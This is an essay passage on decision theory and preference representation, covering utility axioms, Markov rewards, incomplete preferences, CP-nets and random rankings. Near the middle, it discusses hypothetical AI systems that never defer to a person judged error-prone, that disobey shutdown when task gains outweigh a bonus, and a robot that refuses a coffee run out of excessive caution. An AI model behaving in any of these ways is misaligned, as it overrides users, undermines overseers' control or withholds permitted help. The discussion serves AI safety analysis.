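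Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. In one version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million and then the 10% chance of $5 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should not affect which option people prefer.

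Bowling and colleagues defend the axiom with a simple example. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. That seems right, but in Allais's example the shared outcome makes one option certain, and losing a lottery after turning down a certain million may feel worse than losing when both options were long shots. A defender can count the disappointment as part of the outcome, but if any such difference can make it a different outcome, hardly any choice could violate the axiom.

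### Which comparisons the numbers support

The values 10 for S and 0 for V were arbitrary. If the experimenter had set S at 5 and V at 1, then R, which is 40% of the way up, would be 2.6. The theorem allows only changes of this kind, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

These changes preserve ratios of differences but not ratios of the utilities themselves. The step from R to S is 1.5 times the step from V to R on both scales, since 6/4 = 2.4/1.6 = 1.5. But S has 2.5 times the utility of R on the first scale and about 1.9 times on the second, so it is meaningless to say that Mara wants the series two and a half times as much as the run.

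Bowling and colleagues show that a claim about differences in utility is a claim about preferences among lotteries. If A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D, the person is indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. To compare Mara's two steps, we can offer her a choice between a coin toss for S or V and a guaranteed run (R). She should take the toss, because S exceeds R by more than R exceeds V, making the toss worth 5 and the run 4.

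None of this allows comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations. Both are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Their utilities can match exactly even if one would love Cardiff and the other would only dislike it least, so the theorem can't be used to work out who would gain more from the trip. Scores can't be compared between the layers of one person's preferences either, since doubling every score in Mara's family-values row would describe that layer just as well.

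### Strength of preference or attitude to risk?

Theorists disagree about whether a standard gamble measures how strongly someone wants a thing or just how she feels about risk. Suppose Ana is indifferent between $400 and a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1, then $400 has a utility of 0.5. Her utility function is the same whether the first $400 matters as much to her as the next $600, or every dollar matters equally but she would give up $100 of expected winnings to avoid the risk.

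The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to read expected utility theory. In the first, preferences are basic and we derive utilities from them, so the 0.5 just summarises Ana's choices among gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern leaned towards this reading, writing that they had practically defined utility as something whose expected value can legitimately be calculated. In the second, utilities are basic and determine what we should prefer, so they could measure strength of preference. But we can infer that strength from a person's choices among gambles only if she values each gamble at the average strength of its outcomes, and none of the four axioms requires this.

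A measure that does not involve risk would help to separate the two. *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space* (Caldini, 2023) defines cardinal utility for people who can rank differences between options as well as the options themselves, an approach that goes back to Ragnar Frisch in 1926. We could ask Mara whether she would be more pleased to swap the visit for the run or the run for the series. If she said the swaps were equally welcome, the run would be halfway up her scale, and her willingness to accept the spinner at 0.4 would show a taste for risk. However, judgements about differences may be harder to make than choices and harder to check against behaviour.

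Another way to avoid gambles is to ask people how much they would pay for an outcome. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note that a comparison between two chatbot responses counts as one win whether the better response fixes a dangerous medical error or a spelling mistake. They prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always select the model its developer most prefers. So they collected over 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better response. These judgements give cardinal information if each extra dollar is worth the same to the person answering.

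A model trained on these stated payments predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This suggests the payments are not just noise, but the test favoured the first model because only it had trained on payments. The people also named amounts without paying them, and these amounts may depend on an arbitrary anchor, as in the social security experiment.

How much this matters depends on what the utility function is used for. An insurer who wants to know which policy Ana will buy only needs to predict her choices among gambles, not explain them. But someone deciding whether a large benefit to Ana in one part of her life justifies several small losses elsewhere needs to know how much she cares about each.

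### Adding up features

As with the ten building projects, a table of utilities over *n* yes-or-no features needs 2ⁿ entries, but an additive utility function needs only *n* weights. It adds up the weights of the features that an option has:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the option has feature *i* and 0 if it does not. If every combination is available, the best option includes every feature with a positive weight.

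The sum requires preferential independence, which means that a person's preferences over any group of features do not depend on the fixed values of the others. Debreu studied features that vary continuously, like amounts of goods. If at least three of them matter to the person and her preferences are continuous, independence guarantees an additive utility function. This function is unique up to a positive scale factor and a constant, so cardinal utility can arise without gambles. With yes-or-no features, independence is still necessary for an additive function but not always sufficient.

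Preferences over gambles must meet a stricter condition for an additive utility function to represent them. Suppose one coin toss decides between building both the swimming pool and the tennis court or building neither, and another decides between building only the pool or only the court. Each toss gives each project a 50% chance, so an additive function assigns both tosses the same expected utility. A resident who mainly wants somewhere to exercise would prefer the second toss, since it guarantees one of the projects.

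Preferences over food and wine can violate even the weaker condition. Suppose Ana prefers red wine to white with beef, but white to red with fish. A sum with one fixed weight for each wine cannot explain both choices, because whichever wine has the higher weight would be preferred with both foods. An analyst can add a separate weight for each combination of food and wine, or add a feature for whether the wine suits the food, which may be all Ana cares about. With that feature, a sum can represent her preferences again. Independence therefore depends on how the analyst describes the options as well as on what the person wants.

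### Rewards over time

The same difficulty arises when the options are sequences of events. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error, designers usually score a sequence by adding up rewards:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s₁ is the state of the world at the first step, a₁ is the action taken then, and T is the number of steps. This kind of reward function is called Markov because each reward depends only on the current step. It is also compact. If Mara picks one of her three activities on each of 30 evenings, there are about 206 trillion possible sequences, but three rewards are enough to score them all.

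Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give promise-keeping as an example of something such sums cannot easily value. Suppose that on Monday Mara either promises her mother a visit on Friday or doesn't. If she promises, she prefers visiting on Friday to watching her series. Otherwise, she prefers the series. But if the state on Friday records only that she is at home with a free evening, each activity earns the same reward whether or not she promised. The visit would need a higher reward than the series to explain the first preference and a lower one to explain the second.

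As with the wine, a better description solves the problem. If the state also records whether a promise is outstanding, Mara needs six rewards instead of three. However, the designer has to know in advance which facts about the past matter, and recording 20 yes-or-no facts would multiply the number of states by more than a million.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that this limit applies to several kinds of task. In one such task, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions will do. If the state records only the robot's position, no reward function makes these four ways of behaving better than all the others.

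A smaller case with two positions and two actions shows why. Suppose the robot should take a different action in each position, and both ways of doing so earn the highest possible total reward. Then each action must be a best choice in each position, so taking the same action in both would also earn the highest total. Abel and colleagues simulated small random environments and found tasks that no reward function could express under nearly all the conditions they tried. These tasks were more common when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

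Bowling and colleagues identify five axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy to be represented by a sum of rewards. Four are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. This factor may depend on the event but not on the histories. An earlier event can therefore weaken or erase a later preference, but it cannot reverse one the way Mara's promise does. Without the fifth axiom, one can still define the reward for an event as the amount by which it changes total utility, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before.

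Using several reward functions at once is more expressive than using one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that some set of reward functions can characterise any set of acceptable behaviours, as long as each behaviour always takes the same action in the same state. According to Bowling and colleagues, however, the resulting preferences violate at least one of the axioms.

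A utility function over whole histories can assign value to the promise directly. But without further structure, it needs a separate number for each of Mara's 206 trillion possible months and can fit any behaviour, like the function that explained the shopper's apples and oranges. It may also be intractable to maximise or even calculate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who prefers road networks in which a sufficiently short route visits every town. Checking for such a route is a version of the travelling salesperson problem, which can take impractically long on large networks. They argue that such intractable functions are less plausible as descriptions of people, who have limited time to think.

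One compromise they suggest is a reward machine, which has a small number of modes, each with its own rewards. Monday's phone call could switch the machine into a mode in which Mara gets more reward for visiting, and Friday's visit could switch it out of that mode. This keeps the relevant part of her history and ignores the rest.

### One function for every question

All these functions assume procedure invariance, so none of them can fit both the choice and the prices in a preference reversal.

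One response is to treat such deviations as errors by someone who has a utility function but does not always act on it, and analysts often model these errors as random noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from expected utility in systematic ways that noise cannot explain, such as by responding to how a question is framed. An analyst can correct for each known bias, but any bias she misses will look like part of what the person wants.

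The other response is to treat the function as an ideal. Bowling and colleagues argue that evidence of human irrationality does not refute their account, because people's goals are distinct from their behavior in pursuing them. But this distinction isn't enough to determine which of two conflicting answers expresses a person's goal. Sometimes the person can decide. Leonard Savage, who developed a related theory of expected utility, first gave the usual answers to Allais's questions, then decided that one was a mistake and changed it. But two of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to talk out of their reversals refused to change any answers, and a utility function that contradicted those answers would represent preferences they did not accept.

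Economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices, as Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. They can treat deviations from the theory as errors when explaining or predicting choices, and treat the utility function as an ideal when prescribing them. An analyst who fits a utility function to a client's choices and then advises the client to maximise it does both. The analyst has to separate the client's errors from their preferences correctly, and the client has to agree that those preferences reflect what they want.

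## Preferences with gaps, absolute priorities and conditions

Utility functions cannot represent preferential gaps or some preferences that give one concern absolute priority over another, and they can represent conditions such as "red wine with beef" only clumsily. Researchers have developed a separate representation for each of these patterns, but each lacks something that makes utility functions convenient.

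### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Ana could train as a lawyer or as a musician, and prefers neither career. The small-improvement argument, associated with the philosopher Ruth Chang, suggests that she has a gap in her preferences rather than being indifferent. If the legal career paid $500 a year more, Ana would prefer it to the original legal career. So if she were indifferent between the original legal career and music, she would prefer the better-paid legal career to music. But even with the extra $500, she has no preference between law and music. A just noticeable difference can't explain this, because Ana notices the $500 when she compares the two legal careers.

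One reply is that Ana has a preference but doesn't know what it is, because she can't foresee how either career would go. Chang answers with cases where ignorance is a less likely explanation. Someone who has just tasted a coffee and a tea may think neither tastes better, and still think so when the coffee is made slightly more fragrant. Such cases weaken the reply but don't rule it out, because people sometimes can't tell whether they liked an experience they have just had.

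The philosopher John Broome replies that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. The legal career is clearly worse than music if the salary is low enough and clearly better if it is high enough. In between, the claim that the legal career is better may be neither true nor false. On this view Ana has no gap in the strict sense, because a gap requires that neither career is better. The dispute matters less for choosing a representation, because a set of utility functions can represent both views. Each function can stand for a standard that Ana holds or for one way of making "better" precise.

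### Sets of utilities

Let U be a set of utility functions. The rule is:

A ≽ B if and only if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in U

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) traces this approach to the mathematician Robert Aumann, who dropped completeness from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in 1962. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that preferences among lotteries fit the rule for some set U if and only if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity.

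Two of Mara's layers, for example, her wants and her fitness goal, rank the run above the visit, by 4 to 0 and by 10 to 3. If only those two layers counted, she would prefer the run to the visit and have a gap between the series and each of the others. Her family values put the visit first, so including them leaves her with no preferences among the three evenings. If a snack raised the series by one point in every layer, she would prefer the series with the snack to the series without it, but still wouldn't prefer it to the run, as in the small-improvement argument.

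The rule needs no exchange rate between layers, but it often fails to pick an option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two ways to narrow the choice. The first keeps every option that no other option beats, and the second keeps only those that come top under at least one function. They can give different results. Suppose Mara considers only wants and family values, and could watch one episode and then ring her mother, which scores 6 on both. Neither the series (10 and 2) nor the visit (0 and 10) beats this compromise, so the first method keeps it. The second drops it because it never comes top.

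Gaps can also cost a person money over several choices. Ana could swap the better-paid legal career for music, and then music for the original legal career. She would lose $500 a year without accepting anything she considered worse than what she had at the time. She can protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has given up, but then what she chooses depends on her past choices as well as on the functions in U.

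To learn several utility functions, an analyst needs data in which people can keep more than one option. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden utilities and recovered the shape of both from 100 such choices, apart from differences that don't affect the choices. But the simulated person followed their model exactly, and real people may not.

### How common are gaps?

Gaps are hard to observe because most experiments make people choose. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave people 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls, with €15 for drawing their chosen colour. The first urn had a known mix that changed by five balls each time, while the second had an unknown mix that stayed the same. People could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns" and let a random device pick. Someone with a single estimate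 of her chances in the unknown urn should be indifferent at most once, but about half the participants gave this answer several times. Hardly anyone gave it several times when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn.

Cettolin and Riedl conclude that these people had a range of estimates. Someone who puts the chance of red between 40% and 60% cannot rank the unknown urn against a known urn with 50 red balls. The economist Truman Bewley's model represents such gaps with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. Again, one option is better only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. But Nielsen and Rigotti point out that people may like a random pick for its own sake, especially when it reduces their exposure to unknown odds.

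They designed their own experiment to avoid this problem. In the main version, 639 people compared gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Each person made 50 comparisons twice, once with four possible answers, including "I don't know how I rank" the gambles, and once with only the two gambles to choose from. In the four-answer round, an algorithm used each person's answers to choose a gamble for them in a question they never saw. It ignored the "don't know" answers, so people had a reason to give them when a guess might lead to a worse choice.

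In this round, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, the share of people rose to 76%. Uncertain beliefs were not the main cause. Among people who were sure of the chance of a verb, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure, and telling people the probability of the event did not change the overall share. This seems at odds with Cettolin and Riedl's finding that repeated indifference almost vanished without the unknown urn. The random pick, or the word "indifferent", may explain part of the difference.

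When people had to choose, they violated transitivity far more often, and gaps and indifference accounted for about a third of the violations. 95% of people stated a strict preference in one round and reversed it in the other. Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as indirect signs of gaps. Only 2% of people showed neither direct nor indirect signs, so Nielsen and Rigotti say that up to 98% may have incomplete preferences.

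This upper figure is weak evidence. If each person had a 6% chance of making a mistake on each of 50 comparisons, about 95% would reverse at least once without having any gaps in their preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti reply that reversals were most common on the questions where other people most often said they didn't know. That supports a link between reversals and gaps, but people may also make more mistakes on hard questions. The 39% figure is a safer estimate of how many people recognise a gap between simple gambles.

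People can also show hesitation by putting off a choice. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found it hard to choose between two encyclopaedias and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one available. In their experiments, people chose from 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset each time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". A quarter of the participants won a headset from a randomly selected menu. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

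When people who could defer did pick headsets, their choices were generally more consistent than those of people who couldn't defer. Incomplete but transitive preferences also explained most deferrers' behaviour better than utility maximisation did. In the first experiment, people could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get information. The second experiment removed that opportunity. Costa-Gomes and colleagues still acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify a gap in preferences, since someone may defer just to avoid a difficult task. Their questionnaire offers some further support for gaps, because people who scored as indecisive were more likely to defer if they could and to choose inconsistently if they couldn't.

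The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two kinds of gap. A tentative gap comes from limited information and may close once someone has tried the headset. An assertive gap comes from an unresolved conflict of values, and Ana might still have one after years in both careers. A single "don't know" answer could come from either kind of gap.

### How a gap can look like a mistake

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a rational person will look error-prone if she has to choose between options she cannot compare. They assume she has two utility functions and, when they conflict, chooses by a weighted average of the two, with weights that vary slightly from one choice to the next.

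Suppose Mara takes a weighted average of her wants and her family values, and the weight on her wants has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She will always choose the series over the run, because it has higher utility under both functions. But she will choose the series over the visit only when the weight on her wants is above 4/9, which happens about 71% of the time. An observer who assumes that she has one utility function will conclude that she prefers the series to the visit and that she chooses the visit by mistake about 29% of the time.

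This apparent noise is largest where the functions conflict. Let d₁ and d₂ be the number of points by which each function favours one option, with a negative number when it favours the other. The noise is proportional to |d₁ − d₂|, which is |6 − 2| = 4 for the series against the run and |10 − (−8)| = 18 for the series against the visit. A model with the same amount of noise for every pair would not capture this pattern.

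Benavoli and colleagues model an AI assistant that can either act or let a person decide. If the assistant is certain of what the person wants and believes that she makes mistakes, it never lets her decide, because it expects her errors to make the outcome worse. The researchers therefore want people who compare AI outputs to be able to answer that two outputs are incomparable. Their argument relies on a particular way of resolving conflicts, which they do not test on people. It also depends heavily on the assistant's certainty, since an assistant that was unsure of her utilities might still defer to her.

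### Absolute priority

A parent might always choose the car seat with the most crash protection and consider price only when seats protect equally well. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary. No utility function can represent them if protection and savings can take any value on a continuous scale, for the same reason that none can represent the preferences of the coffee lover who considers bread only to break ties.

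Each level of protection would need its own interval on the number line, running from the utility of a seat that saves nothing to that of an equally protective seat that saves a dollar. These intervals cannot overlap, because any extra protection outweighs the dollar. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of protection would have its own fraction. But the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that a numbered list can hold all the fractions but not all the points on a continuous scale. There are therefore too few fractions for every level of protection to have its own, so the function cannot exist.

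Chipman's method solves the problem by giving each option a sequence of numbers. Here the sequence is (protection, savings), and we compare savings only when two options offer equal protection.

With a limited range of options, one number can be enough. If protection comes in whole points and savings never differ by more than $999, then 1,000 × protection + savings ranks the options correctly. Benavoli and colleagues explain why a large weight can fail in other cases, using the example of an AI system that should obey a shutdown instruction however much its tasks are worth. A bonus for obeying works if it exceeds anything the system could gain by disobeying, but that gain grows with the number of tasks, so no fixed bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equal, however well the system did its tasks. The vector (obedience, task value) puts obedience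 first and still separates good work from bad.

Absolute priority becomes harder to accept when outcomes are uncertain. Let A be a safe journey plus one dollar, B a safe journey and C a fatal crash. A parent who gives safety absolute priority prefers A to B and B to C, but no probability *p* makes her indifferent between B and the gamble *p*A + (1 − *p*)C. She prefers B whenever *p* is below 1, and A when *p* equals 1. This violates the continuity axiom and means that no benefit could justify any extra risk of a crash. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that refuses to drive out for coffee because it might kill someone. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. Most parents drive their children to parties, which suggests they give safety a very large weight rather than absolute priority.

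The lower-priority concern may also hardly ever affect the choice, since two seats rarely protect exactly equally. The parent could ignore differences of one point or less, but this can make her preferences cyclic. Suppose three seats have protection scores of 90.0, 90.6 and 91.2, and save her $200, $100 and nothing, respectively. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of price, but the third to the first because of protection. Sorting scores into fixed bands would prevent the cycle, but a tiny difference would then decide the choice when two scores fell on opposite sides of a band's edge.

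### Preferences that hold other things equal

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who once told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that it is better than a square table of similar height, wood and price. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, represents a person's preferences with statements of this kind. For each feature, she names the other features that affect her preference, and then ranks the feature's values for each combination of those others. Ana's net for dinner might be:

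| Feature | Depends on | Preference, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | Nothing | Beef over fish |
| Wine | Main course | With beef, red over white; with fish, white over red |

As a graph, this is an arrow from the main course to the wine. To compare whole meals, we use improving swaps, each of which changes one feature to a value that Ana prefers and leaves the rest alone. Starting from fish with red wine, we can change the wine to get fish with white, then the main course to get beef with white, then the wine again to get beef with red. The net therefore ranks all four meals:

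beef and red ≻ beef and white ≻ fish and white ≻ fish and red

Someone who prefers beef to fish whatever the wine will prefer beef with the wrong wine to fish with the right one. Boutilier and colleagues note that this priority for the earlier feature, the main course, is somewhat surprising because nobody stated it.

Ana may care more about whether the wine matches the main course. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white with fish, and whose preferred main course depends on the wine in the same way. The arrows now form a loop. Swaps lead from either mismatched meal to either matched one, but not between the two matched meals or between the two mismatched ones. The result is a partial order with two best meals and a gap between them.

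Nets without loops can leave gaps too. If Ana's first net also included dessert, and she always preferred cake to fruit, no series of improving swaps would connect fish, white wine and cake with beef, white wine and fruit, because one meal has the better main course and the other has the better dessert. The net doesn't show whether Ana has a preferential gap between these meals or a preference that nobody has asked her about.

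Conditional preference statements are easy to give and take up little space. If the preference about each of ten yes-or-no features depends on at most two other features, 40 lines are enough to cover all 1,024 combinations.

### Finding the best option and comparing two

Finding the best option is easy in an acyclic net (one without loops). We give each feature its preferred value, starting with the features that depend on no others and then following the arrows. Ana gets beef, then red wine. If the restaurant has run out of beef, we set the main course to fish and continue, which gives white wine. Each feature takes only one step. The method works because we could start from any available meal and make these changes in order without making the meal worse, so the final meal is at least as good as all the others.

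To show that one given option beats another, we need a sequence of improving swaps from the worse option to the better one, and the wrong first swap can make the better one unreachable. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. For him, a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt beats a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, because we can improve the second outfit by changing the jacket and then the shirt. But if we change the trousers to black first, we can't reach the first outfit, because changing them back to white would make the outfit worse.

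Many features may create a vast number of routes to try, and some features may have to change back and forth. Boutilier and colleagues show that for yes-or-no features, the number of steps in the comparison grows as the square of the number of features if the net is a tree, where each feature depends on at most one other. For acyclic nets in general, the comparison is NP-hard, so any known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

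Goldsmith and colleagues prove that the comparison is PSPACE-complete when nets may contain loops. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The proof uses the similarity between swaps and planning. A preference statement works like an action that changes one fact when certain conditions hold, so comparing two meals is like checking whether some sequence of actions leads from a starting point to a goal.

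Preferences that depend on each other in a loop can also be inconsistent. Someone who wants her scarf to match her coat, but her coat to contrast with her scarf, could improve her outfit one swap at a time and end up back where she started. Checking a net for such cycles is also PSPACE-complete.

*A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) compares CP-nets with several related languages. One is the lexicographic tree, which puts the most important feature at the top and can let the order of the others depend on its value. To compare two options, we go down the tree until we reach a feature on which they differ.

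Two rankings Ana might have, each listed from best to worst, show what the languages can express. In the first, the main course has absolute priority over dessert: beef with cake, beef with fruit, fish with cake, fish with fruit. In the second, a matching wine matters most: beef with red, fish with white, beef with white, fish with red.

| Language | Main course before dessert | Matching wine first | Comparing two options |
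|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic tree, one feature at a time | Yes | No | Easy |
| Acyclic CP-net | No | No | NP-hard in general |
| CP-net that may have loops | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Any conditional statements | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |

CP-nets cannot represent either ranking because each swap changes only one feature. Neighbouring meals in any complete ranking they produce must therefore differ in just one feature, but beef with fruit differs from fish with cake in two. The most general language avoids this limit by allowing statements that change several features at once or hold regardless of the values of other features. It can express any transitive pattern of preferences, including those with gaps.

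A lexicographic tree can also represent any such pattern while keeping comparisons easy, if a single node may cover several features. However, the tree may then have to list the whole ranking. For Ana's second ranking, a utility function is simpler than any of these languages. It gives one point for beef and two for a matching wine, so the four meals score 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Some uses of a CP-net also avoid the hard comparison. A restaurant listing meals for Ana needs only an order that never places a meal above one that beats it. Boutilier and colleagues show that for *m* meals with *n* features, an acyclic net yields such a list in a number of steps proportional to *nm*². But the list must rank one meal above another even where the net leaves a gap, so a higher position doesn't necessarily mean that Ana prefers that meal.

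## Probability distributions over rankings

Utility functions, CP-nets and lexicographic trees each give a person one fixed set of preferences. But people often change their answers when they face the same choice several times. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), people chose between lotteries and answered some of the questions three times, with other questions in between. Ninety percent of them gave different answers to the same question. Almost all of these changes came when neither lottery was clearly better, so people were not just clicking at random.

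An analyst can treat such changes as errors around a fixed preference. A ranking distribution treats them as changes in the preference itself.

### From rankings to choices

The rankings in a ranking distribution have no ties. A person who faces a menu, meaning the set of options on offer, draws one of them at random, according to its probability, and takes the option it places highest. The probability of choosing option *x* from menu A is therefore:

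P_A(x) = the total probability of all rankings that place *x* above everything else in A

Suppose each of Mara's three layers determines her choice on a third of her free evenings. The table shows her choices among the series (S), the run (R) and the visit (V).

| Layer in charge | Probability | Ranking | S or R | R or V | V or S | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | 1/3 | S, R, V | S | R | S | S |
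| Fitness goal | 1/3 | R, V, S | R | R | V | R |
| Family values | 1/3 | V, S, R | S | V | V | V |

She chooses the series over the run with probability 2/3, the run over the visit with probability 2/3, and the visit over the series with probability 2/3. When all three are available, she chooses each with probability 1/3.

Economists usually describe the same idea with random utility models, in which the utilities of the options vary at random and the person chooses the option with the highest utility at that moment. The two descriptions are equivalent if there are finitely many options and no ties. In a random utility model, the probability of a ranking is the probability that the utilities fall in that order. Conversely, we can turn a distribution over rankings into a random utility model by drawing a ranking of *n* options and assigning utility *n* to the best, *n* − 1 to the next, and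 so on.

These points are only ordinal, and the probabilities don't measure strength of preference either. Mara usually chooses the series over the run because it ranks higher in two layers, by 6 and 2 points, although the run ranks 10 points higher for her fitness goal.

The same numbers could describe a town in which a third of the residents have each ranking and nobody changes her mind. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, calls these the individual and population interpretations. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because the residents would repeat their answers and Mara often would not. Sales records that don't identify the customers may show what share of a town will buy something, but not whether any one customer's preferences vary.

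### Cyclic choices from transitive rankings

Mara usually chooses the series over the run, the run over the visit, and the visit over the series. These choices form a cycle, like the stamp collector's, although each of her rankings is transitive. Three voters who each held one of these rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote, a paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

Mara therefore violates weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that people in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment mostly satisfied. But a ranking distribution limits how strong her cycle can be. No single ranking can put S above R, R above V and V above S, or reverse all three, so every ranking satisfies either one or two of these conditions. Their probabilities must therefore add up to at least 1 and at most 2. Mara's add up to exactly 2. If each were 70%, they would add up to 2.1, and no ranking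 distribution could produce them.

These limits are the triangle inequalities. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), they are the only conditions that choices between pairs have to meet when there are three options. They can rule out a set of choices even when the majority choices form a ranking. Suppose someone picks S over R 90% of the time, R over V 90% of the time, and S over V 70% of the time. The majority choices rank S first, R second and V third, but given the first two percentages, the inequalities require S to be picked over V at least 80% of the time.

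The distinction between cyclic choices and cyclic rankings is central to a dispute about an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize but a higher expected payoff. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when the chances of winning were similar, and the higher expected payoff when the chances were far apart. This can produce a cycle, as with the parent who ignores small differences in the safety of car seats. Each participant faced all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, and on this measure some people's preferences were cyclic.

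Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that majority choices can form a cycle even when none of the underlying rankings does. They imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and her choices form the same two-thirds cycle as Mara's. Nobody would call her irrational, since distances from a given building cannot be cyclic. The researchers tested the triangle inequalities on Tversky's data and on data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations only about as often as a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce by chance.

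Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but argues that this test cannot show that preferences are transitive. He imagines someone who chooses between all three pairs of options in each of 100 rounds. In one case, she follows three transitive rankings, like Mara's, in 33, 33 and 34 rounds. In another, her answers form a cycle in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in the other 34. In both cases, each choice in the more frequent cycle occurs 66% or 67% of the time, which satisfies the triangle inequalities, even though her answers in the second case are never transitive.

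The solution is to record which answers a person gives together, but Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that shows this. Birnbaum also doubts that each answer is independent of the others, as Regenwetter and his co-authors assume. In his own model, a person keeps the same preferences throughout a round and makes independent errors when reporting them. Presenting the same pair twice in a round shows how common the errors are. If a person makes an error with probability *e*, the two answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so differences in 18% of rounds imply an error rate of 10%.

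Birnbaum illustrates the danger with invented data from 200 rounds. The overall choice proportions satisfy the triangle inequalities, but the patterns of answers fit his model almost perfectly if the person's true preferences are cyclic in 66% of rounds. He seems right that proportions alone can't establish transitivity. But his example shows only that hidden cycles are possible, and neither side has much evidence that people have them. We could look for them in Mara's case by asking her about all three pairs on the same evening. If one layer governs the whole evening, her answers should form a ranking every time, apart from errors.

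### A complete test

Larger menus provide further tests. Mara chooses S from {S, R} with probability 2/3 and from {S, R, V} with probability 1/3. Adding V can only take choices away from S, which happens when she ranks V above S and S above R. The difference of 1/3 is therefore the probability of the ranking V, S, R, which comes from her family values.

Block and Marschak generalised this calculation in 1960. For any option *x* in a menu A, they defined:

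q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) P_B(x), summed over every menu B that contains all of A

Here |A| is the number of options in A. The sum starts with the probability of choosing *x* from A, subtracts the probabilities of choosing it from menus that add one option to A, adds those for menus that add two, and so on. If the choices come from a ranking distribution, q(x, A) is the probability that *x* ranks above everything else in A and below everything outside it. Probabilities can't be negative, so every q(x, A) must then be at least zero, and these conditions are called the Block-Marschak inequalities.

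In 1978, Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that the Block–Marschak inequalities are also sufficient. Choice probabilities for every menu come from some ranking distribution if and only if they satisfy all of these inequalities. A researcher can therefore test the whole family of models without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

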